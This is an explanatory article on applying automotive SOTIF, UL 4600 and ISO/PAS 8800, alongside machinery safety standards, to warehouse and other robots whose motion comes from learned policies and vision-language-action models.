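# Applying automotive SOTIF, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 to robots with learned controllers

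## How cars and industrial machines are judged safe

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are standards documents for automated road vehicles. They cover the harm a vehicle can cause even when no part of it has broken and its software runs as intended, a danger that older safety standards mostly leave aside. ISO 21448 covers limits of performance, UL 4600 covers the argument that a self-driving product is safe, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers trained models inside vehicles. Trained models increasingly control the movements of mobile robots, robot arms and legged robots too, so the engineers who build and assess these robots have begun to look at the car industry's work.

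### Hazard, harm and risk

The safety vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. ISO distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the machine's owner has added training, supervision or protective equipment.

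Suppose an ordinary wheeled robot uses an arm to move boxes of up to 8 kg in a warehouse where people also work. This hypothetical robot drives at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. It is one of a fleet of 50, each running 4,000 hours a year, for a fleet total of 200,000 hours. The moving base, the swinging arm and a box held above someone's foot are all hazards. A blow to the face from the arm is rare but serious, and may well carry a similar risk to a bumped shin, which is mild but fairly likely. A crushed carton does not count as harm under ISO 12100, which excludes damage to property.

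The designer of an industrial machine works in a set order, starting with the machine's limits: what people will use it for, how much space it needs and how long its parts last. The designer then lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each and judges whether it is low enough. If it is not, the preferred remedy is to change the design itself, for example by making an arm slower. Guards and protective devices come next, for hazards that the design cannot reasonably remove, and warnings and instructions cover what is left. The designer has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, such as a worker reaching past a robot to grab a box.

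### Protection against faults

A scanner that stops the robot when someone comes near reduces risk only while the scanner, its wiring and its software work. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including software errors. Its parent standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition, IEC (2010), is a "basic safety publication", which means that committees for particular industries derive their own standards from it, and engineers in an industry without its own standard can apply it directly.

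Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones. A relay that welds shut after years of use is a random failure, and its maker can estimate the failure rate from data on thousands of relays. A wrong line of code causes systematic failures. It is present in every copy from the first day, so no wear-out rate describes it, and engineers guard against it with a careful process of reviews, traceable requirements and tests.

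IEC closed the final vote on a third edition of IEC 61508 on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The scope of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), includes a clarification on artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. The related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, and IEC refers readers to outside guidance for the rest.

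ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Under its second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), engineers give each dangerous malfunction an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. They derive the level from the severity of the possible injury, from how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and from how well the driver could still control the car. (That last factor already sits oddly with a robot that has no driver.)

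The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition's Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), opened on 14 October 2026. According to the draft's scope, the standard does not address the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, meaning how well a working system does its job. ISO 26262 therefore covers a brake controller that freezes, but not a camera system that works to specification and still cannot pick out a pedestrian at dusk. The car industry needed further documents to cover such cases.

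In machinery, a safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise risk, such as the stop that the scanner triggers. ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, grades how reliably a control system performs a safety function by Performance Level (PL), from a to e. IEC 62061 also grades this reliability, but uses the integrity levels of IEC 61508. The current edition of IEC 62061, IEC (2021), extended the method to non-electrical technologies, and IEC's *Amendment 2* (2026) updated it in March 2026.

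Each grade corresponds to a range of failure rates. PL d, a common requirement for stopping a robot near people, allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. Over the warehouse fleet's 200,000 hours a year, the weaker end of that range comes to 0.2 failures a year, or one every five years, and a failure injures someone only if a person is in the way. The figure covers only failures of the stop circuit, not whether the arm was making a sensible movement.

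ISO 10218, which ISO reissued in 2025, is the standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot as its maker sells it. The other covers the finished application, usually built by an integrator, a company that combines a robot, tools, sensors and software into an installation at a site. Where a standard for a particular machine deviates from ISO 12100, the general machinery safety standard, the particular standard takes precedence. ISO 10218 is not enough for a robot that drives around. In the United States, a separate series, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots, and its last part appeared in September 2026. According to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), that part covers the duties of companies that use such robots day to day.

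### Three documents for vehicles that work as built

ISO 21448, first published in June 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance. The standard applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms for a correct picture of the surroundings, and it covers foreseeable misuse. It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cyberattacks, and functions that already have trusted test methods, such as airbags. ISO describes the content as an argument framework and guidance. The first edition is still current, but a revision, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

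UL 4600 is published by UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards organisation. The third and current edition, published in March 2023, added trucks, according to the organisation's announcement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard's central idea is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 prescribes the topics the argument must address, but it contains no pass mark, and UL states that it sets no acceptable level of risk.

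UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), formally covers vehicles that can operate without human supervision. UL interprets this scope broadly, naming mining, agriculture, maintenance and small drones, and expects later product standards to tailor the text. The warehouse robot's base fits this interpretation, but its arm fits less clearly because UL 4600 treats driving as the dangerous task.

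ISO issued ISO/PAS 8800, the newest of the three documents, in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a form it uses when an industry wants a text before a full international standard is ready. The specification, *Road vehicles* (2024), covers AI elements in series-production road vehicles, mainly elements that use machine learning. It introduces the output insufficiency alongside hardware and design errors, for cases where a trained component's output fails to meet its safety requirement even though the hardware and code have no fault. ISO has already marked this document for revision too.

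None of these three documents is law, so a company can ignore them unless a regulator, a contract or a court gives them force. ISO 21448 is only guidance even for companies that adopt it. Machinery standards can carry more weight, at least in Europe. Products that follow a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to the catalogue entry for an earlier version of ISO 12100 (ISO, 2003).

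The EU's new Machinery Regulation could take effect without a harmonised general machinery standard. It applies from January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, but the replacement for ISO 12100 is late, and voting on its latest draft closed only on 15 September 2026. The Italian compliance site Certifico notes that the 2010 edition is not harmonised under the new regulation and does not cover all of its requirements.

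### Programmed motion and learned policies

To program a traditional industrial robot, a technician moves its arm to a series of points. The controller stores them, and the arm passes through the same points on every cycle. Because the motion repeats, a safety engineer can watch all of it, measure how close the arm comes to the aisle and put a fence between them.

A learned policy is a trained model that maps sensor readings, and often an instruction, to robot actions. Its developers train it on recorded examples of the task or in simulation, adjusting its internal numbers until its movements succeed often enough. In operation, the model receives new camera images several times a second and outputs the next short movement each time, rather than following a stored path. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes images and a verbal instruction, so a worker could ask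 it to put the damaged boxes on the left-hand pallet even though nobody programmed that job.

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between automation, which follows predefined sequences in structured surroundings, and "embodied AI", which acts through a physical machine and increasingly has to make decisions that depend on context. This flexibility makes embodied AI attractive in warehouses, where boxes differ and pallets are often slightly out of place, but it also means that safety engineers no longer have a fixed motion to inspect.

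Suppose a worker crouches beside a stack of cartons to read a label. The robot's camera produces a sharp image, its computer runs the model without error, and its motors follow the model's output precisely, but the robot still hits the worker's shoulder. The training data contained hardly any crouching people, so the model's output is much the same as it would be for an empty aisle. A technician who examines the robot afterwards finds no faulty parts. A separate safety scanner might have stopped the robot in time, but how far such devices solve the problem is disputed.

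A simple mismatch between components can also cause a failure. Li and colleagues describe a model that developers trained on simulated high-definition images and then connected to a real camera with a resolution of 800 by 600. The camera and the model each work as their makers intended, but they fail in combination.

Nobody can list every situation an automated vehicle will meet, so developers state the conditions in which it is designed to operate, called the operational design domain (ODD). A car's ODD might be motorways in daylight, without snow, up to a given speed. Li and colleagues suggest that a robot's ODD would cover the layout of the workspace, the types of object, the environmental conditions and assumptions about how close people come. The warehouse robot's ODD could specify a level, dry concrete floor, aisles at least two metres wide, lighting above a stated minimum, closed cartons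 of up to 8 kg, and adult staff on foot, with no visitors.

The operational design domain (ODD) will be partly familiar to machine designers, because ISO 12100 already starts from the limits of the machine. However, a learned policy needs a more detailed ODD. "Indoor use, trained staff only" is a good limit for a programmed arm behind a fence, but a learned policy may behave differently when the cartons change colour or low winter sun comes through the loading door. If the ODD omits these conditions, testers have no reason to try them.

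### Why the question has come up now

Cheaper sensors, better models and a shortage of workers are moving robots out of fenced cells, and in 2026 people from both industries began to name the automotive documents as a place to start. Li and colleagues report on a panel at the SAE World Congress, the vehicle engineers' annual meeting. They list ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 among the "useful foundations" for embodied AI, but say the documents need to evolve. This is weak evidence that the documents suit robots, because the panel was at a car-industry event, with panellists from General Motors and the supplier Aptiv, and the report does not discuss which parts would hold for a robot.

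*From bits to atoms*, a September 2026 survey of embodied-AI safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues, divides the history of robot safety into three layers. Functional safety, where they place IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, covers component failures. Physical safety covers the force of contact between robot and person. Behavioural safety covers hazards that arise "from the agent's own decisions" in surroundings it observes only in part. Their main reference points for this layer include ISO 21448 and UL 4600, both developed for automated vehicles. Feng and colleagues add that each layer supplements the earlier ones, so a robot with a learned policy still needs a reliable emergency stop.

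Chip and software suppliers disagree about how similar self-driving cars and robots are. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Scott Best of Rambus calls a self-driving car "a robot with wheels", while Rajesh Velegalati of Keysight says robots and drones have different degrees of freedom, failure modes and power budgets, and far less settled regulation. Both are right about the warehouse robot. It perceives and drives much as a car does, but slowly. It also has an arm, works within reach of people all day and has no traffic law to follow. Its operator can learn from a fleet of only 50, while a car maker would have hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Each automotive concept therefore has to be checked separately to see whether it still holds for the robot.

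## Hazards that arise without a fault

The robot that hit the crouching worker had a functional insufficiency rather than a broken part or a coding error. ISO (2022) divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under particular conditions. For example, a car on cruise control drives too close to the one ahead because the developers never fully specified the following distance. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that contributes in the same way, such as a sensor with too short a range or a computer that is too slow. Both definitions also cover failures to catch certain foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep.

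If the warehouse robot's developers required it to detect people who stand or walk, the requirement omits people who crouch, which is an insufficiency of specification. If they required it to detect people in any posture, and the trained model still misses some who crouch, the problem is a performance insufficiency.

This distinction is harder to draw for a learned policy. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that developers of trained models use training data in place of a detailed specification of safe behaviour. A shortage of crouching people in the data could therefore be either kind. The classification still matters for the repair, because someone has to decide that the policy must account for crouching people before anyone can collect the right images or write a test.

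ISO also treats the component separately from the whole machine. If a camera model misses the worker in the aisle, that is an output insufficiency. The robot may still stop because a separate scanner detects the worker. The camera model's miss is then dangerous only where the scanner also has a blind spot, and ISO calls this combination a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

### From triggering condition to harm

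A system can have a functional insufficiency for years without hurting anyone. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curved roads. This causes no trouble on a straight road. The triggering condition is a slower car ahead on a bend. The radar detects that car late, so the system brakes late and the cars collide.

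In the warehouse, the triggering condition is a person crouching beside cartons. The model recognises that posture poorly, and the hazardous behaviour is an arm that keeps moving through occupied space. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the surroundings, since the same movement hurts nobody if the worker is two metres away. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) breaks the probability of harm into how often the source of the hazard appears, how long the system operates where someone could be hurt, and how likely it is that someone or something brings the event under control.

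Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on that term. They propose defining a hazard simply as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Their definition includes omissions, so a robot that fails to slow down at a blind corner behaves hazardously even though it does nothing unusual.

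Their repair would also help robot makers because machinery and automotive standards define "hazard" differently. Under ISO 12100, the general machinery standard, a swinging arm is a hazard even when it moves as it should. ISO 21448 restricts the word to sources of harm caused by hazardous behaviour. A team that merges a machinery risk assessment with a SOTIF analysis will therefore have two lists of "hazards" that do not match.

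### The process from specification to operation

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the nine clauses of ISO 21448 that set out the work. It begins with the specification and design, which for the warehouse robot would include its sensors, its tasks and its operational design domain (ODD). Analysts then list what the whole machine could do that might hurt someone, such as swinging the arm into a person or dropping a load. They do not confine this search to the ODD. For each behaviour that could cause harm they evaluate the risk, and they set an acceptance criterion for the risk that will remain. (How to choose a number without human drivers as a benchmark is a separate problem.)

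Next, the team searches systematically for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. ISO recommends a range of methods for this. The team then decides whether the design can be safe enough as it stands. In the two-part test that Putze and colleagues quote, the remaining risk must be lower than the acceptance criterion, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Under the second part, a robot that its makers know is dangerous to the people who crouch to count stock would fail even if its average injury rate were low.

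If the design fails, the team modifies the function and starts again from the specification. ISO's headings for these changes include system modification, functional restriction and handing over authority. The developers could retrain the model on examples of crouching people, slow the arm whenever someone is in the aisle, or ban the robot during stocktaking. Handing over authority suits robots less well than cars, because a driver already sits at the car's controls, whereas the nearest warehouse worker may be facing the other way with no means of steering the arm.

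A design that passes goes on to verification, which covers the known hazardous scenarios. ISO has separate headings for sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into motion, so there may be no separate planner to test, and verification then relies more on tests of the complete robot. Validation must also show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Betschinske and colleagues list real-world exploration and long-term fleet testing among the recommended methods. Reviewers assess all this evidence and recommend for or against release. After release, the company monitors the fleet, partly to check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was right.

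The process is less strict than this sequence suggests. Putze and colleagues note that ISO 21448 contains few binding "shall" statements, that these are abstract, and that none of its risk clauses requires a number. Two robot makers could therefore follow the process and produce evidence of very different strength.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number as follows:

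| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Engineers shrink area 2 by changing the system until a scenario no longer leads to hazardous behaviour, or by excluding that scenario from the ODD. Exclusion works only if something keeps the robot out of the excluded conditions. For example, forbidding operation in low sun in the manual is not enough if the loading door can still be open when the sun is low.

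Area 3 shrinks as people discover the scenarios in it. Once someone sees the robot fail to notice a crouching worker, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and the engineers can work on it. A good test campaign may therefore make the list of known dangers longer, and a short list may only mean that nobody has searched thoroughly. Nobody can count the scenarios left in area 3, so engineers have to infer its size from how often testing still reveals unexpected hazards.

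Retraining a learned policy changes its response to many inputs at once, so a new version that handles crouching workers may handle something else worse. Scenarios that engineers had placed in area 1 need at least some retesting after each update.

### Severity and controllability

According to Betschinske and colleagues, analysts drop an odd behaviour from the analysis if every hazard it could cause is either "controllable in general" or results in no harm. Automatic emergency braking that activates for no reason stays in, because the driver behind generally cannot avoid the collision and the collision can cause harm.

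Controllability, a term from ISO 26262, is the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with help from external measures. Putze and colleagues quote a note that counts people near the outside of the vehicle among those involved. However, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis of trained components in automated driving, observes that other road users often have limited ability to control an event when a vehicle has no driver.

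For a worker beside a robot, controllability depends on noticing the movement and getting out of the way. Machinery engineers use a similar factor, the possibility of avoiding harm, when they choose a Performance Level. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot covers one metre in about two thirds of a second, and an alert person with a free aisle behind them might step aside in that time. An arm moving at 1 m/s from 30 cm away leaves 0.3 seconds, and people usually need most of that to begin reacting. The crouching worker, who is looking at a label and has cartons on one side, has little chance of avoiding either. A demonstration in which a fit adult avoids the robot is not enough to call such a hazard controllable.

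An emergency stop button helps only a person who can reach it in time. A safety scanner could count as an external measure, but a team that lists it as a safeguard and also uses it to justify calling the hazard controllable has counted it twice. Putze and colleagues suggest including the automated system itself as a contributor to controllability, since there is no driver to react. That makes it even more important to state how much risk reduction is credited to each of the robot's safeguards.

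People can also cause the contact themselves. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits for robots that work close to people, raises the case of a person who runs into a stationary robot that is behaving correctly. Controllability then depends almost entirely on the person. ISO 21448 adds little unless the robot stopped somewhere it shouldn't have, such as just behind a door.

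Putze and colleagues criticise the screening rule. ISO 26262 grades severity, controllability and exposure, which is how often people are in a situation where the hazard matters. The first evaluation under ISO 21448 omits exposure and considers only whether the other two are zero, and ISO gives no general reason for the change. The criterion "controllable in general" also allows occasional harm, unlike "no resulting harm". The coarse screen does little damage if teams use it only to discard trivial cases, but it is a poor way to rank the remaining hazards, which include nearly all hazards for robots working close to people.

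*When and How Severely* (2026) grades the failures of a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model by severity. It pairs a limit on sensor noise for each driving scenario with a limit on the share of severe failures. A single noise limit proved too strict for four of the six scenarios. According to the paper, two disturbances with the same average error can also carry different risks if one causes severe failures more often. A robot maker could use the same structure, though the severity bands are not yet linked to actual collisions.

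### Faults, misuse and attack

ISO 21448 leaves faults to ISO 26262. ISO concedes that one could interpret a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, but separates them because the remedies differ. A reviewer can find a wrong line of code by reading the code, but not a missing posture. Burton draws the same boundary inside a trained component, assigning errors from the computer or software running the model to functional safety and classing errors from the model's training or architecture as insufficiencies.

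ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend. Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver activates a motorway function in a city and the car misses a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse without changing the system's behaviour, as when a passenger unbuckles a seat belt. The definition excludes deliberately altering the system or using it with intent to harm. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, covers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities.

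These categories hold up fairly well in the warehouse, although the same event can change category when one detail changes.

Suppose a wet box slips from the gripper. If the ODD called for closed cartons of up to 8 kg and a dry floor but did not require the cartons to be dry, this is an insufficiency of specification, and the damp cardboard is the triggering condition. If the specification did include damp cartons and the gripper cannot hold them, the robot has a performance insufficiency. This classification can apply even though the gripper's pads are mechanical, because ISO 21448 allows for non-electronic elements that matter to the intended function. Pads that have worn smooth, however, are an ordinary mechanical failure that calls for maintenance. In each case, the slip is hazardous only if the box could injure someone, because a crushed carton alone is not harm.

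An encoder measures the angle of a joint. If it stops working, that is a random hardware failure, which functional safety covers. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, specifies performance level (PL) d for Class II robots and PL b for Class I. An encoder that meets its specification but is too coarse for a movement near someone's hand has a performance insufficiency.

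**A worker leaning on the arm** is foreseeable misuse, which robot makers already have to consider. *Current Safety Legislation of Food Processing Smart Robot Systems* (2023) lists reasonably foreseeable misuse among the topics in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. ISO 21448 also distinguishes misuse by its effect. If the policy responds to the extra load as it would to a heavy box and pushes back, the leaning is direct misuse and a triggering condition. If the arm carries on as normal and the worker is too close to get away, the misuse is indirect.

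**The robot misreads an instruction.** A worker asks for the damaged boxes on the left-hand pallet, and the robot goes to the pallet on its own left, where a colleague is kneeling. If the developers never specified whose left is meant, the specification has a gap. If they did and the model still gets it wrong in a noisy aisle, the model's performance is insufficient. ISO lists "divergent human expectations" among the causes of hazardous behaviour, so the case is in scope. Most misread instructions only put boxes in the wrong place and are screened out when severity is assessed. The remaining cases are hard to address because ISO defines intended functionality as specified functionality, and nobody can write down in advance every sentence a worker might say to a VLA.

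**Someone places a sticker to deceive the camera.** Because this is deliberate, it falls under security rather than ISO 21448. An ordinary shipping label might expose the same weakness in the model, and that label would be a triggering condition. Burton groups robustness to natural variation, such as changes in lighting, with sensitivity to deliberately deceptive inputs. It makes sense for a robot maker to test for the weakness once and give the result to both the safety team and the security team. Only the security team needs to estimate how likely an attack is, since that can't be inferred from a rate based on accidental labels.

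### Koopman's case for a wider definition

All of this work defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that this definition is too narrow for vehicles without a human driver. They write that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. ISO 21448 drops that assumption but still focuses mainly on crashes and keeps the same definition of risk, which counts only injury to people.

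The evidence comes from incidents on American roads. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, often because a vehicle had stopped to avoid a crash. No case definitively led to an injury, but the delays put people at risk. Separately, a manufacturer had programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, so cars that did this were behaving as their developers intended.

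Koopman and Widen trace such incidents to four jobs that human drivers used to do: coping with unforeseen situations, noticing when conditions had become unsuitable, fitting in with other road users, and obeying legal and ethical limits. They doubt that developers can find enough of the unknown hazards before release, because there may be very many that are each very rare. To illustrate the ethical problem, they imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject that system even though it reduces net harm.

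They propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must meet, only one of which is sufficiently low risk. Loss would include damage to property and the environment, injury to animals and harmful side effects on society. Risk would cover patterns of losses and how much these matter to the people affected. UL 4600 already does part of this, since it includes property damage and addresses the risk of the whole product. Koopman's later *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) more bluntly equates the absence of unreasonable risk with "not dangerous enough to be recalled". James (2026) reports that in June 2026 Koopman included household robots among the machines whose developers struggle to judge acceptable safety.

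Nolte and colleagues agree that narrow technical definitions leave things out, but reply that a broader vocabulary already exists. General risk standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and engineers can widen "harm" to include violations of what people value, such as mobility or legality. Nolte and colleagues think the new term "loss" mainly moves the complexity elsewhere. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) defends the absence of unreasonable risk as the top claim of a safety case, provided developers state the remaining risk openly, because developers who make this claim are not promising the public zero risk.

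Koopman and Widen argue that a standard should state the wider meaning of a definition outright, because companies that want to save money will choose the reading that is cheapest to comply with. Their point about incentives is persuasive, but their reading of ISO 21448 is less so, because the standard's prohibition of unreasonable risk to specific road users already rules out some of the bad trade-offs they describe. ISO's catalogue entry for the planned second edition still has the original definition.

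A warehouse robot that stops safely in front of a fire exit creates a hazard similar to that of a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. The existing definition can cover this, because a blocked exit can lead to injury, but only if analysts look beyond collisions when they list hazardous behaviours. The robot also has no driver to notice that the floor has become wet, so either the robot or a named person has to detect when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). Fairness between groups is harder to include. A fleet could reduce injuries overall while shifting the remaining ones from permanent staff to the night cleaners, and a single injury rate per operating hour would show only the improvement.

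## Whether machinery standards already cover performance limits

Robots are machines, and machinery already has many safety standards, but researchers who work on driverless off-road machines mostly think something is missing from them. Mohamad, Avula and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines*, describe a driverless forwarder, a vehicle that carries logs out of a forest. They write that machinery has no standard similar to ISO 21448 (SOTIF), so their project is adapting it to forest machines. One idea is to use a drone to spot people whom the terrain hides from the forwarder. Kumar and Bagalwadi (2025), in *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF Analysis for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles*, also found no dedicated standard. They used ISO 19014 and IEC 61508 for faults and borrowed ISO 21448 for the perception system.

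Both papers assume that the machinery standards leave a gap in covering performance limits. The argument for this gap rests on three premises about the standards, some stronger than others.

### The argument that there is a gap

Engineers use ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 to grade how reliably a safety function works, not whether it suits its application. ISO's drafts for a new ISO 12100 define reliability as the ability to perform a required function under specified conditions, for a given time, without failing. A scanner that responds to everything in its specified field for ten years is reliable in this sense, even if somebody mounted it where a stack of cartons blocks its view of the aisle. According to ISO, the draft companion standard on validation covers well-tried safety principles and the conditions for ruling out particular faults. The same limit applies to farm machinery. The draft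 control-system standard for tractors, ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry*, went to committee ballot on 28 October 2026 and still covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour.

A Performance Level (PL) may not apply to a learned policy at all. If the scanner is responsible for stopping the warehouse robot, the integrator can treat the policy as ordinary control software, which needs no PL. This is sensible as long as the scanner stops the robot whenever the policy does something dangerous.

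The machinery definition of a fault is broader than this premise suggests. ISO's drafts define a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state, and a note lists deficiencies in specification and design as causes, along with breakdowns. A requirement that omits crouching people could therefore count as the cause of a fault in machinery, although the note does not help anyone find the omission. An automotive engineer would call the same omission an insufficiency of specification.

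**The guidance on machine learning leaves out the difficult cases.** In January 2021 ISO published ISO/TR 22100-5, a six-page technical report on applying ISO 12100 to machine learning, which is still the current edition. According to ISO's summary, the scope excludes both machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects and safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors.

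The effect of the first exclusion depends on what "limits" means. The warehouse robot has a top speed, a set driving area and an arm of fixed length, so it acts within physical limits and the guidance applies. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that accepts any spoken instruction has no comparable limit on its tasks. The exclusion of AI in safety systems is clearer. It rules out a trained camera system that can tell a person from a carton, which many robot makers would like to use so that the robot does not have to stop for both.

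ISO gives several examples of machine learning with no effect on safety. One is a packaging robot that works out how to load pieces of different sizes onto a pallet. Another is a laser cutter that learns how to use 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups to free cut parts from a metal sheet. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so the machine's choice of pins doesn't affect their safety. A third machine recognises weeds by camera and sprays them, while the operator sits in a cab that keeps the herbicide out. In the last two cases a physical barrier separates people from the results of the model's decisions, whereas the warehouse robot, which also stacks pallets, has no fence.

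The one example with safety implications is an automated guided vehicle that chooses its own route and speed among people. ISO compares it with a vehicle on fixed routes and lists the extra risks: higher speed, harder acceleration, sudden changes of direction and driving where there is too little clearance. The remedies are sensors that detect bystanders, a detection field that adapts to the vehicle's speed and position, and a speed limit low enough that contact does no harm. The risk estimate covers only collisions, not falling loads. ISO nevertheless concludes that the ISO 12100 method can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery if the manufacturer specifies the intended use and its limits, but those limits are hard to specify for a VLA.

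**No general machinery standard supplies a process for unknown hazardous scenarios.** This is the strongest of the three premises. ISO bases the principles of ISO 12100 on "knowledge and experience of the design, use, incidents, accidents and risks" of machinery. This works well for a lathe or a press, which has decades of such knowledge behind it, but a learned policy in a newly opened warehouse has no accident record. In the second draft of the revision, the headings under hazard identification are human interaction with the machine, the machine's possible states, and unintended behaviour or foreseeable misuse by the operator. There is no heading for finding scenarios that nobody has thought of or judging how many remain, which is a large part of the work under ISO 21448.

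### What ISO 12100 and the sensor standards already cover

The best argument that machinery standards already cover performance limits starts with ISO 12100's broad definition of a hazard, which does not require a fault. A designer who lists the warehouse robot's arm as a hazard has to reduce the risk of it hitting a worker, whatever the cause, including poor light, a worker's crouching posture or a coding error.

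The designer can also assume that the arm may move anywhere within its reach, at top speed, at any moment, and protect people against that. Because this protection does not depend on the policy, nobody has to predict which images will confuse the policy. Unknown scenarios also matter much less, since a scenario that only the policy handles badly can't hurt anyone.

Fences and automatic stops cannot make a car safe beside other traffic if it may steer in any direction at motorway speed. The car's safety depends on its perception, so SOTIF engineers put a lot of effort into finding the conditions in which perception fails. A fence or an automatic stop can often make a slow robot safe if it can stop within a metre or two, which is a good reason not to apply the whole of ISO 21448 to robotics.

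The reply still depends on sensors that detect people, which machinery standards also cover. IEC 61496 covers protective equipment such as light curtains and laser scanners. Where such a product standard lacks the necessary provisions, developers can use IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification for sensors that protect people. IEC says the specification gives special attention to systematic capabilities, which include how well a sensor detects what it should. Its main topics include the classes of object to detect and their physical properties, the indoor and outdoor influences that can degrade detection, and tests for these. It also covers confidence information that a sensor can supply with its output, and has an annex on the size of children's body parts.

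According to IEC, a sensor in a public place may also need to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. The document ties the performance classes for sensors to the existing functional safety levels. A later part, IEC (2023), adds guidance on interference from surrounding objects, missed detections, false alarms, and algorithms for combining several sensors.

The premise about reliability is therefore true of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 but not of machinery standards as a whole. A developer using IEC TS 62998-1 would class low winter sun through a loading door as an environmental influence, and one using ISO 21448 would class it as a possible triggering condition. Both would run much the same test. However, IEC TS 62998-1 covers only sensors used to protect people, so it does not address whether a policy grips a carton by its loose lid. An integrator who buys a scanner certified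 under a product standard may also have no reason to consult the specification.

### A separate safety-rated layer

The worst-case argument depends on a layer of conventional safety equipment around the learned policy. In the warehouse robot, the policy would send movement commands to the motor drives. A safety scanner, connected to its own controller, would monitor the space around the robot. When anything entered that space, the controller would slow the motors or cut their power, whatever the policy had commanded. The controller's logic is short and fixed, so engineers can inspect it and grade it in the usual way. (How much distance the robot needs, and how hard it may touch someone, are separate calculations.)

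ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions keep AI-controlled equipment safe. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a proposed technical specification under the same title would give further guidance.

The layer deals well with the crouching worker because a scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor detects the worker's lower legs whether they stand or crouch. The scanner responds to any object and does not have to recognise a person. The layer fails if cartons stand between the scanner and the worker, or if the arm reaches over an obstacle into space that the scanner does not cover. Those are also performance limits, but an engineer can draw them on a floor plan, unlike a gap in training data.

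The disadvantage is that the robot stops for a misplaced carton as readily as for a person, so it might hardly move in a busy aisle. The maker will be tempted to shrink the protected area or to let a trained detector decide which objects the robot should stop for. The second choice makes AI part of the safety function, and the layer is no longer conventional.

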